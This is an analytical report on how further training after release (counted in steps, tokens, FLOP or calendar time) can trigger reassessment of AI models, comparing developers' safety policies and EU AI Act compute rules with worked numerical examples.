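# Accumulated fine-tuning compute and update counts as triggers for reassessing AI models that keep training

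## How further training is counted and what a reassessment trigger does

Developers of large AI models usually test a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. They measure, for example, how much it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the results help them decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Those results describe one set of weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep changing the weights after release, a practice known as continual training, so someone has to decide when the old results no longer apply.

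*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each round, the company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user sessions, turns them into a training signal, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the new version through automatic tests. A new version can go live every five hours. The tests are meant to catch versions that have become worse, whereas a safety assessment has to catch versions that have become better at something dangerous. Half a year at that pace would produce more than 800 versions, and nobody is going to run a full assessment, with the complete set of dangerous-capability tests and the accompanying risk analysis, on every one.

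A reassessment trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges a developer to test the model again. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that an assessment covers a specific configuration, so anyone who relies on it should name the changes that would call for a new one. Besides the weights, the configuration includes the standing instructions, filters, document retrieval and request routing, and a count of training doesn't register changes to any of these. The paper also suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that the EU's AI Act covers, similarly combines short automated checks at "trigger points" with a full assessment when there is reason to think the old one no longer holds. A company may define these trigger points by elapsed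 time or training compute, among other things.

Further training deserves its own trigger because it now accounts for much of the improvement in models' capabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

### What happens in training

The initial training run is called pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a long stream of text, and the training program measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss). The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Each adjustment of the weights, computed from one batch of data, is called a gradient step, or update. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

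Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller or more specific set of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small chess models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible play, and then used RL on chess puzzles, where the model earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

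### Steps, tokens and FLOP

The amount of training has three obvious measures: gradient steps, tokens processed, and floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. A rule of thumb connects them:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, write the same formula as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens per batch and S the number of steps, because D = BS. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the formula to put training runs of different sizes and lengths on one scale.

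The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each of its N parameters, or 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes two sets of derivatives, each taking about as much computation as the forward pass. The total is therefore about 6N operations per token.

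The token count D includes repeats. In one worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens.

The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, this was typically under 10% of the total, but the share grows with the length of the text. Under the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, the missing compute, as a fraction of the 6ND estimate, is roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's internal width. With a width of 8,192, which is typical for a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 5% for texts of 5,000 tokens, and at around 100,000 tokens the true compute is double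 the estimate. A 6ND counter will therefore undercount training on long documents or long agent sessions. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number of active parameters, which is how Shen and colleagues define it. The rule also needs a separate adjustment for low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay fixed.

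### Why step counts travel badly

Steps are the easiest thing to log, but the same training can take many steps or few depending on the batch size, which developers choose.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports three training runs of a model with about one billion parameters. Each run used 608 billion tokens, then another 50 billion while the learning rate was lowered to zero. One run used batches of 1,024 documents throughout, another used 4,096, and the third started at 1,024 and doubled the batch size twice.

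| Batch size (documents) | Gradient steps saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | – | 2.549 |
| 4,096 | 75% | 2.551 |
| 1,024 rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 |

The three models came out almost the same. With documents of 4,096 tokens, a trigger set at 10,000 steps would have fired after 42 billion tokens in the small-batch run and after 168 billion in the large-batch run.

There is a limit to how far this goes. For any target loss, Kaplan and colleagues find that the number of steps S and the number of training examples E satisfy

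(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min is the fewest steps that could reach the target and E_min the fewest examples. A developer can get there with twice the minimum of both, and the batch size that does this is the critical batch size. With smaller batches, the same loss might take 1.1 times the minimum data and 11 times the minimum steps. Very large batches reverse the two figures. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) replaces the 1 on the right with a quantity that depends on how noisy the gradients are over the run, but the shape of the trade-off stays. Up to the critical batch size, then, the data a developer needs for a given loss varies by at most a factor of two, while the number of steps has no ceiling. Token and FLOP counts are imperfect here, just a good deal less so than steps.

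The learning rate is a harder problem because none of the counts reflect it. An update at a tiny learning rate barely changes the weights, but it still adds one step, one batch of tokens and the usual FLOP to the log. Merrill and colleagues doubled the learning rate when they quadrupled the batch size, following a standard rule for the optimiser they used. A developer who didn't make that adjustment could log the same tokens and FLOP but end up with a different model.

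### Reinforcement learning costs more per token

In RL, unlike in fine-tuning on existing text, the model has to generate the text first, which takes about 2N FLOP per token. Shen and colleagues add up the compute for a common method: 2N to generate each token, 2N to run it through a fixed copy of the model (which keeps the trained version from drifting too far), and 6N for the update. The total is 10N per token, or 8N without the fixed copy. A log of only the updates would therefore cover 60% of the compute with the fixed copy and 75% without it.

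The gap widens if the developer discards most of the generated text. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and fine-tunes on those. The Commission tells companies to count all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training, each kept token takes 20N operations to generate and 6N to train on, for a total more than four times what the plain formula gives.

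RL also makes step counts less useful as a measure of further training. In the chess experiments, one fine-tuning step covered 524,288 tokens. One RL step covered 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, and each attempt could run to 3,072 tokens, so a single RL step could involve twelve times as many tokens and twenty times as much compute. The RL learning rate, however, was thirty times lower than the peak rate in fine-tuning. A total of "steps since release" would be hard to interpret for a model trained with both methods.

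### A worked example

For example, pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After release, the developer trains it on another 1 billion tokens a day. At some point the developer also fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, passing over the set five times.

| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
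|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| One day of further training | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| The same day, if the training is RL at 10N per token | 1 billion | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.011% |
| 1,000 examples, five passes | 25 million | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00017% |

Training on the small set uses one-fortieth of the compute of a day's routine training but can take more steps. The small set takes 500 steps in batches of ten examples, and the day's training takes 250 steps in batches of 4 million tokens.

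At this rate the daily training needs 150 days to reach 1% of pretraining compute, a little over four years to reach 10%, and 41 years to match it. (If the developer trains the same amount every day, a compute trigger is really just a calendar. It only adds information when the rate changes.)

### What a trigger has to specify

"Reassess after a certain amount of further training" leaves four things open, and each can change the result by a lot.

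A developer can count further training in steps, tokens, raw FLOP or effective compute, which adjusts FLOP for improvements in training methods. For RL, the developer also has to state whether generated tokens count.

The threshold can be absolute or relative. At the daily rate of training above, an absolute threshold of 10²² FLOP would trigger a reassessment after 24 days, and a relative threshold of 1% of pretraining compute would trigger one after 150. A relative threshold gives a developer who uses twice as much compute for pretraining twice the allowance for later training, whether or not the later training has become any less potent. An absolute threshold treats models of different sizes unevenly, since 10²² FLOP trains a model of 7 billion parameters on ten times as many tokens as a model of 70 billion.

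The baseline is the point where counting starts and, for a relative threshold, also the quantity to divide by. It could be the end of pretraining, the release, or the last full assessment. Accumulated fine-tuning compute here means the FLOP spent on all training since the last full assessment. Developers should log it directly, because subtracting one estimated total from another would not show how much training happened in that period. The European Commission accepts estimates of total training compute that are accurate to within 30%. That may be reasonable for deciding whether a model is large, but for the 70-billion-parameter model, 30% is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about twelve years of the daily training.

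Baselines are also harder to apply when a model branches. If a developer trains two copies separately and then averages their weights, each copy may have stayed under the threshold. Adding the two amounts seems safer, and the Commission's guidelines include both in a merged model's total compute.

A poorly chosen reset rule can disable the trigger. If the count returns to zero with every new version, and a new version appears every five hours, the count for the 70-billion-parameter model never exceeds about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is below any plausible threshold. Resetting after each short automated check causes a milder version of the same problem, because many small changes can accumulate without anyone reviewing them together. The count should return to zero only after a full assessment of the current weights.

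### How a trigger can fail

Even with all four choices made well, the count is only a proxy for the model's capabilities. The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it was writing about whole training runs, where models differ enormously. The test for a reassessment trigger is narrower. The count should rise when the model's dangerous capabilities rise and stay low when they don't.

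A reassessment trigger can fail in two ways. A missed change occurs when the model gains a capability that would alter the safety assessment while the count is still under the threshold. A false alarm occurs when the count crosses the threshold but a full assessment finds nothing new. These failures differ in severity. A false alarm wastes staff time and computing, and repeated false alarms will tempt a developer to raise the threshold. A missed change leaves a model in use under an assessment that no longer describes it.

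In the worked example, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Suppose the 1,000 examples teach the model something dangerous and the daily training teaches it nothing dangerous. Any compute threshold high enough to allow a single day of routine training without a reassessment will also miss the 1,000 examples, and a threshold low enough to catch them will trigger a reassessment every 36 minutes during routine training.

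## Compute triggers in developers' safety policies, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy that used multiples of effective compute to decide when a model had grown enough to need testing for dangerous capabilities. For fine-tuning, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used elapsed time. None of the three set a threshold in gradient steps, tokens or FLOP of fine-tuning. By the end of February 2026, all three had removed the compute multiples.

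### A test at every 4x and every three months

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, was the first to adopt a compute trigger, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the danger they pose, and each level requires stronger security and tighter controls on use than the one below. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, so it needed to notice when one was approaching ASL-3. It committed to testing for this after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

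Effective compute here means roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in methods. If a developer doubles the FLOP and also makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises 4x and a test is due. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through the model's performance, such as its loss on a fixed test set, so nobody could read even the original multiple off a training log.

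Anthropic combined the 4x interval with a safety margin. It designed its tests to warn early, aiming for a 6x gap in effective compute between the warning level, W, and the dangerous level, 6W. In the worst case, a model passes one test just under W and reaches the next just under 4W. That second test gives a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching 6W. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue while the evaluators worked.

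The arithmetic holds only if capabilities rise smoothly with effective compute and the evaluators know the value of 6W. The policy gives no measurements to support either number. Anthropic added that higher safety levels might require tests at every 2x increase.

The 4x rule hardly matters for a model that keeps training after release. If methods stay the same, the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example would take about 123 years at its daily pace to use the three additional pretraining runs' worth of compute needed to reach 4x. Under the three-month rule, it would be tested again after using 0.6% of its pretraining compute. Better methods would shorten the 123 years, because effective compute also counts them, but Anthropic evidently didn't want to depend on that and set a separate schedule for fine-tuning.

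### The 1% allowance

Version 1.0 also addressed the problem of small training sets, at least on paper. Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it could do something sufficiently dangerous either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools. An assessment on these terms covers both the weights as they are and whatever someone could get out of them within that 1% limit.

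If we treat cost as proportional to compute, the 1,000 examples that caused so much trouble in the worked example use about one six-thousandth of this allowance. Had the evaluators really established what 1% could buy, neither the examples nor the first 150 days of routine training would have made the assessment out of date. A fairly natural trigger follows from this: reassess when the training since the last full assessment exceeds the allowance which that assessment tested. Anthropic didn't write such a rule. (It would have needed a time limit as well, because fine-tuning methods improve and 1% buys more each year.)

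Evaluators can try only a few of the many ways to use the 1% allowance. Anthropic's post *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) acknowledges that no one can guarantee that testing will reveal every relevant capability. It also finds no clear line between trying very hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. A thorough evaluator will therefore end up doing some of the training that the assessment is supposed to anticipate, while a less thorough one will certify a 1% margin without having explored much of it.

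### Six months of accumulated fine-tuning

Under version 1.0, according to the same post, Anthropic tested frontier models that had reached 4x the compute of the most recently tested model, both during training and before release. It also retested its most capable model every three months to account for better fine-tuning. The quarterly retest would not have covered a smaller model, however much Anthropic had fine-tuned it.

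By October 2024 Anthropic had found several ways it had fallen short of its policy, and its page of policy updates still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk area, available techniques couldn't give confident predictions across the 6x margin, so the evaluators relied on observation and rough estimates instead of designing the tests to establish it. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

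The three-day delay is trivial, but the missing margin is more serious because the 4x interval was safe only if the 6x gap was real.

Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, dropped both the 6x margin and the 1% allowance in favour of more general requirements, and doubled the three-month interval to six. Anthropic's explanation was that the shorter interval had pushed teams towards testing often, at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The new rule also changed the form of the trigger. A short preliminary assessment now decided whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment, which is Anthropic's name for a full assessment. The wording is the same in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 31 March 2025, and in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective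 14 May 2025. A model is notably more capable if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- It does notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, which the policy defines as 4x or more in effective compute.
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

If neither condition was met, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary, but its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

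The six-month condition is the closest any of these developers came to a trigger based on accumulated fine-tuning. Its baseline and reset rule are good because only a comprehensive assessment sets the count back to zero. Its unit, calendar time, is less satisfactory. Anthropic used it because it did "not yet have a metric to estimate the impact of these improvements more precisely".

A calendar-based trigger does not depend on the pace of training. If the developer in the worked example did ten times as much training in the same period, the reassessment would still come on the same day.

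In another respect, the calendar trigger is broader than the compute trigger. A footnote explains that "other capability elicitation methods" include better prompting and agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Neither changes the weights or adds training compute. Under the six-month rule, a model whose weights haven't changed is still reassessed, because people have had six months to learn how to get more out of it.

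### What the 4x meant by version 2

The 4x condition had also changed from a count to a measure of capability, expressed in units of compute. Version 2.2 defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. To apply this definition, a developer runs automated tests and converts the score to a multiple using a curve that relates scores to compute.

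In principle, that design is attractive for continual training, because a small set of examples that produced a large jump in dangerous skills would show up as a large multiple, however few FLOP it had used. But the definition refers to pretrained models, and Anthropic planned to track the metric during pretraining, on a weighted collection of datasets in areas such as coding and science. The company called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Fine-tuning kept a time-based trigger because nobody had yet worked out how to put its effects on the same scale.

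Version 2 also required evaluators to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning and expert prompting, to leave some headroom in case someone stole or modified the model in the following months, and to informally forecast how much the results would improve with further training before the next round. If a model scored just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow it less than the usual 4x of further training until stronger safeguards were in place. This is a sensible improvement on a fixed interval, because a model near a threshold can improve less before crossing it.

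### Risk Reports instead of multiples

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite that drops the 4x trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release. The report covers all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally, and describes their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

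The phrase "significantly more capable" has no number attached. In version 2, the similar phrase "notably more capable" had two.

The comparison behind the phrase has also changed. Version 3.0 compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, compares it with all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document that accompanies a release) or elsewhere. Each published analysis can therefore raise the threshold for the next. This is reasonable if every analysis is thorough. If some are brief, several modest improvements could each fall short of "significantly" but add up to a large one, and only the next Risk Report would consider them together.

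The rewrite dropped the 4x rule, but that rule had little bearing on continual training, and some form of review is still due at least every six months. Version 2 required a comprehensive assessment, with new tests where needed to make the case. The rewrite instead requires a Risk Report, a written argument about the company's models taken together. The report has to include test results for each model in scope, but Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group, and the policy sets no limit on how old the results for a retrained model can be. Since version 3.4, a report may also describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, a period in which a developer updating at Cursor's pace would produce 144 versions.

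Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the newest on 2 December 2026, and the reporting cycle is in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as one of its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. That possibility would also have undermined the old 4x interval, which relied on smooth improvement.

Version 3.4 still uses effective compute, but only in a footnote on what it would mean for AI progress to double its pace. Anthropic's example is a baseline year in which compute and the efficiency of methods each grow 3x, for 9x overall. At that rate, effective compute grows 3x in six months and 4x in about seven and a half. Successive generations of models would therefore have met version 2's 4x and six-month conditions at roughly similar times. A single model that keeps training after release could take much longer to reach 4x.

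### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) explains why it rewrote the policy but does not mention the 4x trigger. Its main reason is that capability thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, yet passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter either, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also cites slow government action and the possibility that it might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

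These reasons bear indirectly on the 4x trigger, which set when Anthropic should check again that a model was safely below a threshold. Such a schedule is less useful once the stronger safeguards are already on (Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025) and it is unclear whether a model has reached the threshold. The argument is weaker for thresholds that models have not yet approached, because regular tests can still show that a model is well below them.

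### OpenAI

OpenAI started with the shortest interval between tests. Its draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) replaced the compute multiple with a description of which releases need testing. It requires testing for new frontier models, and for incremental updates to an existing model only if they bring an unexpectedly large rise in capability. The framework's two danger thresholds are High, which requires strong safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development as well. Footnote 6 ordinarily exempts fine-tuned versions of a model below High from testing.

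The framework says OpenAI could release better models more often thanks to "reasoning advances that can unlock new capabilities without as much training". It uses this to argue for tests that can keep up with frequent releases, backed by occasional deeper investigations, and not explicitly to argue against the 2x rule. But if less training now produces more capability, raw compute has become a worse guide, because any fixed amount of it allows more change than it used to. Effective compute is supposed to correct for this, but only works if someone can estimate how much more capability each unit of training now adds. Anthropic was saying at about the same time that it could not do so for fine-tuning.

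OpenAI's rule for updates is partly circular, because someone must measure an update's capabilities to find out whether they have risen unexpectedly. The quick tests are presumably meant to do this, in which case they are the real trigger and the rule is only as sensitive as they are. Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" also excludes a rise that OpenAI planned, although a large planned rise would probably bring the model under the rule for new frontier models.

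The exemption in footnote 6 matters more for continual training. It rests on the assumption that fine-tuning rarely takes a model from below the High threshold to above it. That seems plausible for a model far below the threshold but much less so for one just under it, and the exemption covers both. Anthropic's version 2, by contrast, let its officer reduce the amount of further training for a model that had only just stayed under the threshold.

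OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explicitly names further post-training as a reason to update the report on a model. A developer can tell without running any tests that post-training has taken place, so this criterion avoids the circularity.

In August 2026 a finding about capability prompted OpenAI to impose restrictions and pause an RL run. No compute count was involved. The case supports testing during training, since a test reserved for the finished model would have come too late to pause the run. It is weaker evidence against compute counts, because OpenAI had no compute threshold in force by then.

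### Google DeepMind, METR and Naver

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had the same two-part structure as Anthropic's first policy, but with a longer compute interval. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions left out both numbers. The September 2025 version requires a further risk assessment when a new model version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This is close to OpenAI's rule for updates and is circular in the same way.

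METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy, has published a template that calls for testing each time compute doubles and after each post-training phase. The phase rule is attractive because developers don't have to estimate how much a phase has changed the model. It suits a developer who fine-tunes a model, releases it and then stops. When retraining never stops, there are no obvious phases, so the developer has to decide what counts as one. Testing after every five-hour cycle would be unworkable, but if a phase ends only when the developer says so, the developer can avoid testing by never declaring a phase over.

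In 2024 Naver, a South Korean internet company, adopted a rule similar to Google DeepMind's original one. Naver's rule calls for an evaluation every three months, or earlier if performance has increased sixfold. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, adopted a policy the same year that used a benchmark score instead of compute. A score above 50% on a public coding benchmark would trigger a full set of dangerous-capability tests. A benchmark score is easy to check and reflects capability directly, but a model can cross a fixed threshold only once, and coding skill is a rough guide to other dangers.

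If effective compute grew a hundredfold, a developer would test six times under a 2x rule, three times under a 4x rule and twice under a 6x rule. The companies were building similar models at about the same time, so their different multiples seem to reflect differences in judgement and resources more than in evidence about how fast dangers grow.

| Policy | Trigger | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
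| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4x; every three months | Effective compute; calendar | Replaced October 2024 |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | 4x, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Effective compute, from automated tests; calendar | Replaced February 2026 |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months; separate analysis of "significantly more capable" models | Calendar; judgement | Version 3.4 in force |
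| OpenAI, draft framework (December 2023) | More than 2x; major algorithmic breakthrough | Effective compute; judgement | Replaced April 2025 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | New frontier models; updates with an unexpected rise in capability | Test results and judgement | Multiple dropped |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Further post-training is a ground for updating a report | Event | Added in 2026 |
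| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Every 6x; every three months of fine-tuning | Effective compute; calendar | Numbers since dropped |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Test results and judgement | Replaced the numeric rule |
| METR, template | Each two-fold increase; after each post-training phase | Compute; event | Model text for developers |
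| Naver (2024) | Sixfold increase; every three months | Performance; calendar | Adopted 2024 |
| Magic (2024) | Above 50% on a coding benchmark | Test score | Adopted 2024 |

### Numbers or judgement

The reasons for dropping compute multiples are mostly practical. Anthropic used one for a year but could not establish the safety margin that justified it. It also never worked out how to express the effect of fine-tuning in the same unit, just as fine-tuning and RL were becoming a larger source of improvement. Fixed deadlines took time away from improving the tests, and a developer may learn less from a poor test on schedule than from a good one two months later. A company that sees a worrying result shouldn't need to wait until its model reaches a multiple before acting, as OpenAI's pause in August 2026 illustrates.

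The argument against relying on judgement is that outsiders find it much harder to check than a fixed trigger. Anthropic could admit that its tests were three days late only because they had a due date. If a developer wrongly decides that its new model is not "significantly more capable", outsiders cannot point to a rule it has broken. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because the people making the judgement work for a company that wants to release the model. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic similarly defended setting thresholds for test results in advance as a protection against "production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", while admitting that the thresholds might be crude or arbitrary.

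Thresholds stated in words need as much interpretation as numerical ones. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the threshold in version 3.1 in April 2026, revised it again in version 3.4 in July, and acknowledged in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

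Still, I think the multiples were never as checkable as this argument assumes, and it would be a mistake to mourn them too much.

The effective-compute figure depended on datasets and weightings that Anthropic chose internally and had reserved the right to change, so an outside auditor could not have recomputed it from a training log. The calendar rule was easier to verify, and version 3 still has a calendar rule. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This review can establish whether a Risk Report came out on time, but it does not cover whether Anthropic's substantive judgements were right.

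Raw FLOP and token counts would be far easier to audit, but they are less closely related to capability, and none of these developers adopted them for fine-tuning. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy combined numbers with judgement. The two numeric conditions set a minimum, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could only add assessments to it. Under this rule, a poorly chosen number would lead to some unnecessary testing or leave a gap that the officer could still fill, and outsiders would still have a deadline they could check.

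## Compute and modification rules in law

Developers dropped compute multiples from their safety policies, but the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models still use the FLOP used in training to decide which models they cover. Both counts include training after pretraining. The laws require new assessments mostly in response to changes in capability and the passing of time, not after a set amount of further training.

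### The EU's lifecycle rule

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider and must document it. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

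The Act doesn't explain how to treat a model that keeps changing, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do. The guidelines aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act when enforcing it. Since August 2026, that enforcement has included fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model, so a company that retrained its model every five hours for years would still be responsible for only one model.

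This prevents a provider from restarting its compute count by issuing a new version number. But it means that no amount of the provider's own training creates a "new" model that would need a fresh assessment. For models with systemic risk, the Commission relies instead on a continuous duty to assess risk, with more thorough work "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle". Providers of other models only have to keep their documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data up to date, which doesn't require testing for dangerous capabilities.

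Under paragraph 31, providers have to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, they should monitor the model's actual and expected compute throughout its life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Under one recital of the Act, the total includes computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which could be read as excluding training after release. The Commission evidently counts that training too, since monitoring compute throughout the model's life would otherwise serve no purpose.

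A model can cross a cumulative threshold only once. If pretraining alone took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model crossed the threshold before anyone outside the company used it, and further training can't trigger it again. Continual training can trigger the threshold only in models that start below it, and in practice only in those that start just below it.

The guidelines do contain one trigger that can apply later. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP may argue, using benchmark results and other evidence, that the model still lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts this, the provider must notify it again when any fact behind the decision changes substantially. This trigger is better designed than the threshold it supplements because its baseline is a written record of what the model could do, but it covers only providers who have won an exemption.

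### What the Commission counts

For most general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training text that the developer later discards. On a narrow reading of "directly", the same reinforcement learning run could therefore count as 6N per token under the first rule and 10N under the second.

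Providers can leave out compute spent on evaluations, on failed experiments and on training auxiliary models, such as the ones that score attempts in RL. They can also leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model whose outputs they use to train another, a method called distillation. If a developer trains a released model on the outputs of a stronger unreleased one, it must count the compute used to generate those outputs and update the released model, but not the compute used to train the stronger model, so a large gain in the released model's capability could add very little to the count.

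### When an outsider becomes the provider

A company may also modify somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning one whose weights are available for download. It becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. (If the outsider fine-tunes through the original developer's online service, the developer may count as the one modifying the model, since it controls the weights.)

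The one-third rule never applies to a developer updating its own model. The final guidelines state this explicitly, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The drafters may have considered a stricter rule. Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes an earlier proposal that set the modifier's threshold at a third of the Act's fixed thresholds, and compares one of the resulting figures to a threshold for the original provider.

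For ordinary full fine-tuning, the size of the model cancels out of the one-third rule. If a model with N parameters saw D tokens in its original training, a modification on M tokens crosses the threshold when

6NM > ⅓ × 6ND, or M > D/3

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that small and large models would be treated equally. The threshold achieves this, but it treats models of the same size differently if they were trained on different amounts of data. An outside modifier can train a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold if the model was originally trained on 15 trillion, but on only about 670 billion if it was originally trained on 2 trillion. The Commission gives no safety reason for this difference.

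If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The EU thresholds for the 70-billion-parameter model from the worked example, which used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining, are as follows.

| Threshold | Whose training counts | Further training needed | Time at 1 billion tokens a day |
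|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | Outside modifier | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 14 years |
| A third of 10²³ FLOP, if the original compute is unknown | Outside modifier | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 79 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Original developer | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 24 years |

A company doing the same training can become a provider in under three months or in 14 years, depending on whether it can estimate the original compute. Training on the 1,000 examples that might have taught the model something dangerous used 1/200,000 of the higher allowance.

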